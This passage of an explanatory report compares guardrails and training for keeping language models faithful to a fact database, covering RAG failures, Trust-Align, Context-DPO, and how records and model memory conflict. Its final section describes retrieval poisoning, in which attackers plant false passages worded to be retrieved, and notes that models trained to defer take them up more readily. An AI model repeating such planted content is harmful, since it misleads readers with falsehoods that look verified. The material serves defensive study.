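Filters have gaps in what they check. HaluGate skips its main check when there is no source to compare with, and AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* excludes the model's reasoning text from what the guardrail covers. A trained disposition can affect the reasoning too, and operators don't have to switch it on. But an operator who moves to a newer model loses it unless that model's developer trained for the same behaviour.

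Whether the disposition carries over to unfamiliar situations is much less certain. The model mentioned earlier wrote "I don't know" only when the prompt told it to, so it had learned to abstain on request rather than to abstain in general.

Long conversations create another problem for the model, because its earlier answers become part of its input. Suppose it gives Answer B, and a few messages later the user asks, "How much of that 9% came from commuters?" The input now contains both the wrong 9% and the 6% in Record 2. If every training example had a single question, none of them showed the model going back to the record to correct an earlier answer. A guardrail that compares the new answer with the records can run the same check at any point in the conversation, although AWS notes that Bedrock's default setting doesn't support conversational uses.

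A user can also push for agreement, for example by writing, "Just admit it, the cut was a success." OpenAI found political bias on emotionally charged prompts, which gives some reason to expect that the model may agree. A grounding check may not help much. If the model writes "Yes, the cut was a bold success", the wording closely matches Record 4, and a lenient checker could accept it.

Later fine-tuning is probably the greatest threat to a model's grounding. If an operator fine-tunes a grounded model to sound friendlier and the new examples don't reward grounding, the training could change the weights that produce it. In Lin's experiments, preference training for helpfulness alone added more wrong claims than correct ones to biographies. GPT-5.1 also did worse than GPT-5 on the FACTS grounding test, though OpenAI may have changed many things between the two. Neither case follows a model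 first trained for grounding, so both are only indirect evidence. Mixing grounded examples into the later training should reduce the risk.

The argument is therefore strongest for a fixed model that answers familiar kinds of questions one at a time. Outside those conditions, somebody has to check the answers to see whether the disposition still holds.

### The case for guardrails

A guardrail is useful partly because it is separate from the model. Fine-tuning that makes the model less faithful to the database doesn't change the guardrail. An operator without access to a closed model's weights can still check its output. When a reader complains, the operator can also consult a log of which words the guardrail flagged, how it scored the answer and what threshold applied, which the model's weights don't record.

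Guardrails are also quick to change. If the operator discovers that the model keeps confusing calendar years with financial years, a rule that flags every answer containing a year could be running the same day. A training fix would need new examples, a training run and tests for side effects.

An operator can change a guardrail's threshold quickly, but a stricter threshold stops more sound answers as well as catching more faults. When Mulakkayala and colleagues raised the threshold of their claim checker from 0.10 to 0.90, its recall rose from 78.9% to 91.0% but its precision fell from 46.4% to 33.1%. The operator needs a better checker to improve both recall and precision.

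### Using both

Training works better for anything that requires writing a good answer, such as combining two records, attributing an opinion or explaining what the records leave out. A guardrail works better for catching plain contradictions that still occur and for enforcing rules that change often. Using both makes sense for most services with a fact database, provided the guardrail's checker makes different mistakes from the checker used in training. Choosing a model from another developer for the guardrail may help, but confirming that the mistakes differ requires human labels.

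The operator can also send stopped answers back to the model for a second attempt. In the example with both training and a separate guardrail, the guardrail stops 130 answers. If the second attempts have the same fault rate and the guardrail works equally well on them, readers end up with about 956 sound answers instead of 846, and 27 faulty ones instead of 24. Only about 17 questions go unanswered. Real results would be worse, because the model is more likely to fail on a question it has already failed on once.

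A guardrail's alarms are a poor way to notice that a model has lost its training. In the same example, the guardrail stops 13% of answers. If an update undid the training completely, the guardrail would stop 15%. The rise is small because most of the alarms are false in either case. The operator would need about 2,400 answers from before the update and 2,400 from after it to distinguish that rise from chance (two standard errors). If people checked the answers without error, they would see the fault rate rise from 6% to 10%, and about 370 answers from each period would be enough.

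## Retrieval systems: gains, conflicts and wrong records

In a RAG system, a model trained to stay with its records can use only those the retriever chooses. The model then has to use them, read them correctly and add nothing from outside. The table shows how an answer to "How did bus trips change after the fare cut?" can fail at each step.

| Failure | Example | What training the answering model can do |
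|---|---|---|
| The retriever misses the record | Record 2 never reaches the model. | Teach it to reply that the records lack the figure |
| The model ignores the record | It has Record 2 but answers 9%, a figure from its weights. | Teach it to prefer the record |
| The model misreads the record | "Trips rose 5%", which is the neighbouring city's figure | Make the error rarer with examples that contain similar figures |
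| The model pads the record | "Trips rose 6%, helped by a mild winter." | Penalise the unsupported addition |

Retrievers often miss the answer. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, gave models the top five passages for each question and checked whether those passages supported at least one accepted answer. The passages supported no accepted answer for 338 of 948 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and for 705 of 1,000 from QAMPARI, whose questions each have many correct answers.

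Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a database holds the answers to 1,000 questions and the retriever finds the right record for 900 of them. If the model uses the record 90% of the time, reads it correctly 95% of the time and avoids padding 90% of the time, about 693 answers will be correct and free of padding. Training that raised all three rates to 98% would increase that number to about 847. Only a better retriever could raise it above 900, although a well-trained model would admit that it lacked the record for the other 100.

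A partial miss is harder to handle, because when a model receives Record 2 without Record 3, nothing in its input shows that a comparison exists.

### Self-RAG and RAFT

Self-RAG (2024), an older method that shaped later work on training models for retrieval, trains a model to write special markers as it answers. Some trigger a search, and others record whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports what the model has just written. The model therefore controls part of the retrieval and can skip it when a request needs no facts.

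RAFT (retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, 2024) trains a model to answer questions about one specialised collection of documents. Some training examples mix the passage that holds the answer with irrelevant ones, so the model learns to pick out the right passage and quote it. The others leave out the helpful passage but keep the correct answer as the target, which pushes the model to memorise the collection. Memorising can help the model answer when the retriever fails, but it is unsuitable for a model that should answer only from a fact database, because a memorised answer has no record behind it and goes out of date when the database changes.

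### Trust-Align

Trust-Align, the method from Song's group, also removes helpful passages from some examples, but it makes a refusal the right answer. The researchers built the training data as follows:

1. They collected about 10,000 questions from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, a set of Reddit questions that need long answers.
2. They retrieved 100 documents for each question and picked five that covered the accepted answers as well as all 100 did.
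3. They mixed these with unhelpful documents in various combinations, which gave about 70,000 pairings of a question with documents. For the unanswerable ones, they chose documents that resembled the helpful ones but did not contain the answer.
4. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B answered them all and made at least one error in about 40,000 answers.
5. The researchers ranked the faulty answers by severity and used roughly the worst half as losers in preference pairs. GPT-4 wrote the winners by joining the accepted claims and their citations, and unanswerable questions got a standard refusal.

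DPO on the resulting 19,000 pairs produced the final models. The table shows how often each error occurred among the 40,985 faulty answers. One answer can contain several errors.

| Error | Share of faulty answers |
|---|---|
| Leaving out or getting wrong the accepted claims | 36% |
| Answering when the documents lack the answer | 32% |
| Adding redundant citations | 31% |
| Citing documents that do not support the statement | 23% |
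| Refusing when the documents contain the answer | 21% |

Song's group also changed how to score such a model. Suppose a question has five accepted answers and the documents contain three of them. Under the usual method, a model that recalls all five from its weights gets full marks for recall, while a model that keeps to the documents can get at most 60%. *Trust-Score* counts only the three answers that the documents support, so a model that keeps to the documents can earn full marks, and a model that also recalls the other two gains nothing.

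The complete score is an average of three parts:

Trust-Score = (F1 for refusals + F1 for correct answers + F1 for citations) / 3

The refusal part is the average of two F1 scores, one for refusing the right questions and one for answering the right ones. On QAMPARI, where 70.5% of the questions should be refused, a model that refused everything would get an F1 of 83% for refusing and zero for answering, so its refusal part would be 41%.

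Llama 3 8B trained with Trust-Align beat FRONT, an earlier method for improving citations, by 12.6 points on ASQA, 36.0 on QAMPARI and 17.7 on ELI5. Refusal scores rose by 24 to 48 points. FRONT's model had 7 billion parameters, so some of the gap may come from the different starting model. Answer correctness improved for all nine models on QAMPARI, but for only five on ELI5 and two on ASQA. Song and colleagues attribute the mixed results to models answering from memory, which inflates their scores.

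The standard refusal makes no claims, which suits a question such as "How many students took the bus?" when no record mentions students. It doesn't suit "Did the bus-fare cut work?", because the best reply, Answer A, gives the figures and then explains what can't be concluded from them. Trust-Align treats a question as answerable if the documents support even one accepted claim, so a model trained on its examples learns to choose between answering and refusing. Training for a fact database would also need examples of replies that answer part of a question and decline the rest.

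Authored-Sentence Credit, the 2026 reward from Pham's group, led models to answer questions they should have declined. Trust-Align could still help newer methods like this one, because its preference pairs with unanswerable questions target that fault.

### Context-DPO and stubborn models

A model may also receive the right passage and still answer from memory. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Context-DPO* with passages that contradict well-known facts. They took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, had GPT-4 write an accurate passage around each fact, and then replaced a name in the passage.

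In one example, the facts are changed so that the footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question is who heads the country of which Moore is a citizen. Komšić counts as the "faithful" answer, and Charles III, the true answer, counts as "stubborn".

On questions that depended on one altered fact, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 12.1% of the time and the real-world answer 56.7% of the time. Older and smaller models followed the passages more closely. Llama 2 7B, for example, gave the passage's answer 61.5% of the time. All these models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the pattern fits the FACTS leaderboard, where some models that were better at recalling facts were worse at staying within a document.

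Context-DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that follows the supplied passage over the one that repeats what the model learned earlier. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer when one fact in the passage had been altered. Each model was tested with two prompts, one telling it to follow the passage and one presenting the passage as somebody's opinion, and the column gives the better result.

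| Model | Before | Best prompt | Fine-tuning on faithful answers | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Training on preference pairs worked far better here than fine-tuning the model to imitate example answers, perhaps because only the pairs mark the remembered answer as worse. But fine-tuning had so little effect that that training run may have been weak. On a similar task, fine-tuning alone raised PIC-LM's average score by 13 points.

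Training's advantage over prompting shrinks when a question depends on a chain of altered facts. Llama 2 7B followed 52.7% of those chains after training and 50.7% with the best prompt. The gap stayed wide for Mistral 7B, which followed 46.7% after training and 26.7% with the best prompt.

Two features of the test limit its usefulness to operators. Bi's group chose famous subjects so that the models would have strong prior knowledge to override, whereas a model has probably never seen a small company's leave policy and so has little knowledge that would conflict with it. The scoring also rejects any answer that mentions the original fact or disputes the altered one. "The passage names Komšić as president of the United States, which is probably a mistake" would fail, although it would be more useful to a reader than "Komšić" alone.

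### When the records and the model disagree

When a record conflicts with a model's memory, the model may be out of date or the record may be wrong. The two cases look the same from within the conversation. How far to trust the record depends on how reliable the database and the model's memory each are for that kind of fact.

Let *r* be the probability that the record is right and *m* the probability that the model's memory is right. Assume that their errors are independent and that two wrong answers never match. They then agree only when both are right, so they disagree with probability 1 − *rm*, and the probability that the record is right when they disagree is:

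P(record right | they disagree) = r(1 − m) / (1 − rm)

Bus fares change often, so the model's memory of them might be right only 70% of the time, against 98% for the operator's fare table. When they disagree, the table is right 94% of the time (0.294 / 0.314). For the date of a famous battle, the model's memory might be right 98% of the time and a carelessly typed list 90% of the time. The list is then right in only 15% of disagreements. Under these assumptions, the record is more likely to be right than the model's memory whenever the record's accuracy, *r*, is greater than the memory's accuracy, *m*.

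Context-DPO's examples are all extreme cases in which the passage is false and the true fact is well known. They teach a model to follow the passage regardless of how plausible it is. A service that needs its model to use more judgement must train it on several kinds of examples.

Sometimes the model's training data is out of date. For example, it may contain a fare of 2.00 when the database gives 1.50. A good answer gives 1.50 and the date of the record. The training pairs should use real changes, such as new prices or new office-holders, and give the old value in the rejected answer. If the examples include dates, the model can learn to favour a recent record over what it memorised when the fact is likely to change.

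**The record is wrong.** Suppose a typing error has turned Record 1 into "The fare fell from 2.00 to 15.00." The error is clear without outside knowledge, since 15.00 is more than 2.00. The answer should report what the record contains and point out the contradiction. It should not quietly change the figure to 1.50, because a reader who looked up the record would find a different number. Trainers could make such examples by planting errors that can be detected from another record or by simple arithmetic. Each example would have two losing answers, one that repeats the error without comment and one that silently corrects it.

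Two records may disagree, as when the authority reports that trips rose 6% and an auditor reports 2%. The answer should give both figures and say who produced each. If the records include a reason for the difference, for instance that the auditor left out free trips, the answer should give it. Averaging the figures to 4% would produce a number that neither source reported. In training, the losing answers could include one that gives the average and one that mentions only one source.

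Some records disagree only because they apply to different periods. For example, a 2022 contract may set a notice period of 30 days, and a 2024 amendment may change it to 60. The amendment applies to a notice given today, but the original still applies to one given in 2023. A model that always picks the newest record would get the 2023 case wrong, so the training examples need to include questions about the past as well as the present.

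**No record answers the question.** Suppose someone asks how the fare cut affected students, and no record covers them. The model should say so, and could add the overall figure, clearly labelled as covering all passengers. Training on Trust-Align's unanswerable questions teaches a model to refuse, but it would need separate examples to learn to add the overall figure.

Training has to combine examples where the model's memory is outdated with examples where the record is faulty, because a model trained only on the first kind would learn to follow every record and one trained only on the second would learn to discount them.

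### Rewarding support first and truth second

Rewarding a model for answers that its documents support gives it no reason to notice when a record is wrong. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that judges each sentence of an answer in two steps. It first decides whether the supplied documents support the sentence. It then reasons from that result and its own knowledge to decide whether the sentence is true.

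Ma's group illustrates the need for this with a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document correctly gives 1949 as the year the novel was published, but the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it. According to the paper, he wrote it in 1948. The example is closer to a misread record than to a wrong one, and a strict support checker should already reject the answer because writing a book and publishing it are different events.

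The training data came from Chinese-language questions that people had typed into Tencent's search engine. One annotator marked whether the documents supported each sentence. Another then checked whether the sentence was true, using web searches and reference works as well, and wrote a short reason. Of the four possible combinations, a sentence that is supported but false matters most for a fact database.

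The reward model first learned to imitate these judgements and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

r = c + 0.5 f

where *c* scores its verdict on whether a sentence is correct and *f* scores its verdict on whether the documents support it. Rewarding *c* alone made it worse at finding errors than imitation had. About 87% of the labels in the data are "correct", so a judge can do well by approving nearly everything. Only the version with an extra reward for catching errors, and an extra penalty for missing them, clearly improved.

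It is still a poor detector. The table gives F1 scores for finding incorrect sentences.

| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained on a score for the whole answer | 0.256 |
| Trained on whether each sentence is correct | 0.319 |
| Support first, then correctness, without written reasoning | 0.324 |
| Support first, then reasoning, then correctness | 0.338 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.345 |

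If 13% of the sentences are incorrect, a judge that marked every sentence incorrect would score 0.23. Each added step helped, but most of the gain came from judging sentences separately rather than judging support first.

Training an answering model with both the reward model and another model that scored usefulness raised correctness by up to 30.3% and usefulness by up to 35%. These are the best results from several tests, so typical gains were smaller.

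With this design, the judge's memory can also conflict with the record. If a fare changed last month, a judge that learned the old fare may mark the correct answer as supported by the record but false. An answering model trained on those verdicts would learn not to rely on new records, which defeats the purpose of the database. The annotators avoided this by looking up the facts, and a judge for a changing database would have to do the same.

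It might be safer to use such a judge to help the people who maintain the database. Every sentence it marks as supported but false points to a record that may contain an error. The maintainers could check that record and correct it once for all later answers, without letting the model overrule it.

### When the whole database is wrong

If language models had existed in 1543, when Copernicus published his case that the Earth goes round the Sun, a reader could have asked one trained on church texts whether Copernicus was right.

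If the database holds the same church texts the model learned from, a model trained to defer to the records will answer that the Earth stands still and cite a passage as support. The answer will pass any check that it matches its source. A model that deferred less might have reasoned its way to some doubt, but the training makes that less likely. If the database holds Copernicus's book, the same training helps the reader, because the model will follow the book over what it learned from the church texts.

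The most serious objection to training a model to defer to a database is that it will repeat the database's errors, with citations that make them look verified. A single mistake in a widely used database could reach thousands of readers in the same confident wording.

The model can report the source without endorsing it, which answers part of the objection. A good answer in 1543 would be: "The texts in this database say that the Earth stands still. They were all written before Copernicus's book and do not discuss his argument." The reader can tell from the dates that the database cannot settle the question. If the database also held Copernicus's book, the answer should also give his view and point out the conflict.

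Weak evidence suggests that presenting text as someone's view makes models report it more accurately. The more successful prompt in the Context-DPO experiments did this and also instructed models to follow the passage. With it, three of the four models followed the passage more often, but Llama 3 8B did so slightly less often. Because the prompt combined attribution with an instruction, these results don't show how much the attribution contributed.

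Attribution, dates and warnings have several limits. The reader in 1543 named Copernicus, which prompted the model to look for his argument. If the question had been "Does the Earth move?", nothing would have prompted the warning. A model also needs a second source to flag a conflict, and a model trained on the same texts as its database has none. Attributing every claim would make plain facts seem doubtful. A reader who wants a yes or no may also take the attributed claim as the answer.

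Finding out that a settled view is wrong takes research, which a model answering from a fixed set of records doesn't do. Even current AI agents, which have more freedom, don't independently look for evidence against their own conclusions, according to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google on how to make such agents trustworthy sources of knowledge. Training a model to defer to a database therefore leaves the correction of errors to whoever maintains the database.

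### Who maintains the database and where its claims come from

The person who chooses the records has more influence over a deferential model's answers than over an ordinary model's. If the transport authority runs the bus database, it can leave out the neighbouring city, and every answer will be selective even if the model reports the records accurately. Readers can judge how selective the answers are only if they can see who supplied each record and what it is based on.

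Forethought proposes a tool for this called *provenance tracing*. A reader who saw "Trips rose 6%" could open a tree of its sources, which might lead to Record 2, then to the authority's annual report, then to ticket-machine counts and the assumption that each ticket equals one trip. The system would break documents into single claims, follow their citations, estimate links that the writers left implicit and give each source a reliability score. It would also look for circular citations, where several sources appear to confirm a claim but all trace back to one another.

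RAG makes the last step, from an answer back to its documents, comparatively easy to trace because the system has a list of the passages it supplied. The list doesn't prove that the model used them, as the stubborn answers show. Errors also build up along the chain. Software that traced each link correctly 95% of the time would get a chain of three links right 86% of the time and a chain of ten only 60%. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building the system but says errors and costs could limit it. It also expects the reliability scores to be more contentious than the citations, since people disagree about whom to trust.

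Marchal's group wants agents to provide an audit trail for their conclusions. On request, an agent would explain which tools it used, how it vetted its sources, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and what would invalidate its conclusion. For Answer A, a revised count of trips in either city might do so. The explanation would have to reflect how the agent actually reached its answer, and the researchers note that current models can settle on an answer first and then make up plausible reasoning for it.

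The paper also calls for tests of whether a model keeps its knowledge consistent as facts change. After learning that there is a new pope, for example, a model should update related claims about the Catholic Church's views. A database has the same problem when one record depends on another. If a monthly pass costs 30 single fares and the fare changes, the recorded price of the pass becomes wrong even though nobody has edited it. An operator could reduce this risk by storing which records depend on which. The paper reports no experiments, so it is still unknown whether any of this improves answers.

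There has been some practical work on better databases. Sourbut and Jacobson (2026), in *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs*, announced a competition in June for ways to build reliable knowledge bases with AI. The organiser is the Future of Life Foundation, or FLF. Entrants had until 19 July to submit methods that gather sources, record how their claims relate to one another and help a reader assess them. FLF wanted methods that would work on three very different questions:

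- **The origin of COVID-19.** The evidence is extensive and people still disagree about it.
- **Whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole.** Scientists regard the matter as closed, so the task is to show what their confidence depends on.
- **Whether eggs are healthy.** The question is vague, and the answer may differ from person to person.

FLF set aside about $200,000 for prizes and reported on 1 October 2026 that it had awarded more. The judging criteria are whether a submission would help someone reason better about a case and whether other people could build on it. These criteria are broader than accurate retrieval, and a prize doesn't establish that a model answers better from the resulting database.

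The dispute over COVID-19's origin shows why a database should keep rival assessments separate. In 2024, two people debated the question for more than 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided that the virus had passed naturally from animals to humans. Yet six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence gave results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude. A database that merged the six into one figure would hide this disagreement. A model could answer much better from six separate records, each with its author and assumptions.

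### Planted falsehoods

Attackers sometimes plant wrong records. To mislead a RAG system, an attacker has to write a passage that the retriever will pick for a certain question and that the model will then use in its answer. The attacker can get the passage retrieved by repeating the likely wording of the question in it. Training the model to defer to retrieved text makes it more likely to use the false passage.

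Context-DPO's test passages closely resemble a competent attack, with one false name inserted into an otherwise accurate and fluent description. Training made all four models follow such passages much more often. Bi and colleagues present this increase as an improvement, which it is for a carefully controlled database, but the results also suggest that training could make a model more likely to repeat a planted falsehood when its database collects pages from the open web.

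Requiring a second source is only a partial defence, because an attacker who can plant one page can plant more. The sources must be independent, and tracing their origins would help check this. Ordinary publishing can create false agreement too. Marchal's group cites an estimate that AI now writes all or part of about 9% of American news articles, so several articles that repeat a claim may have got it from similar models.

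Marchal and colleagues propose that a digital signature should accompany content along the whole chain of people and agents that handle it. If somebody altered Record 2 after the authority signed it, the signature would no longer match, and the system could refuse to use the record or warn the reader. They would also test agents by attacking this chain and checking whether the agents notice. They acknowledge that tracking who wrote and handled everything could expose people to surveillance.

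A valid signature proves who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. A dishonest employee with permission to sign could still issue a false one. An operator can limit that risk by having a second person approve changes to important records, and by keeping old versions to undo a bad edit and find the answers that relied on it.

Training can add a little protection at the last step, when the model answers. The preference pairs could include planted passages that are identifiable by their origin or date, with preferred answers that decline to rely on them. The model would need to see each record's source and signature status in its input, because it can't recognise a good forgery from the wording alone.
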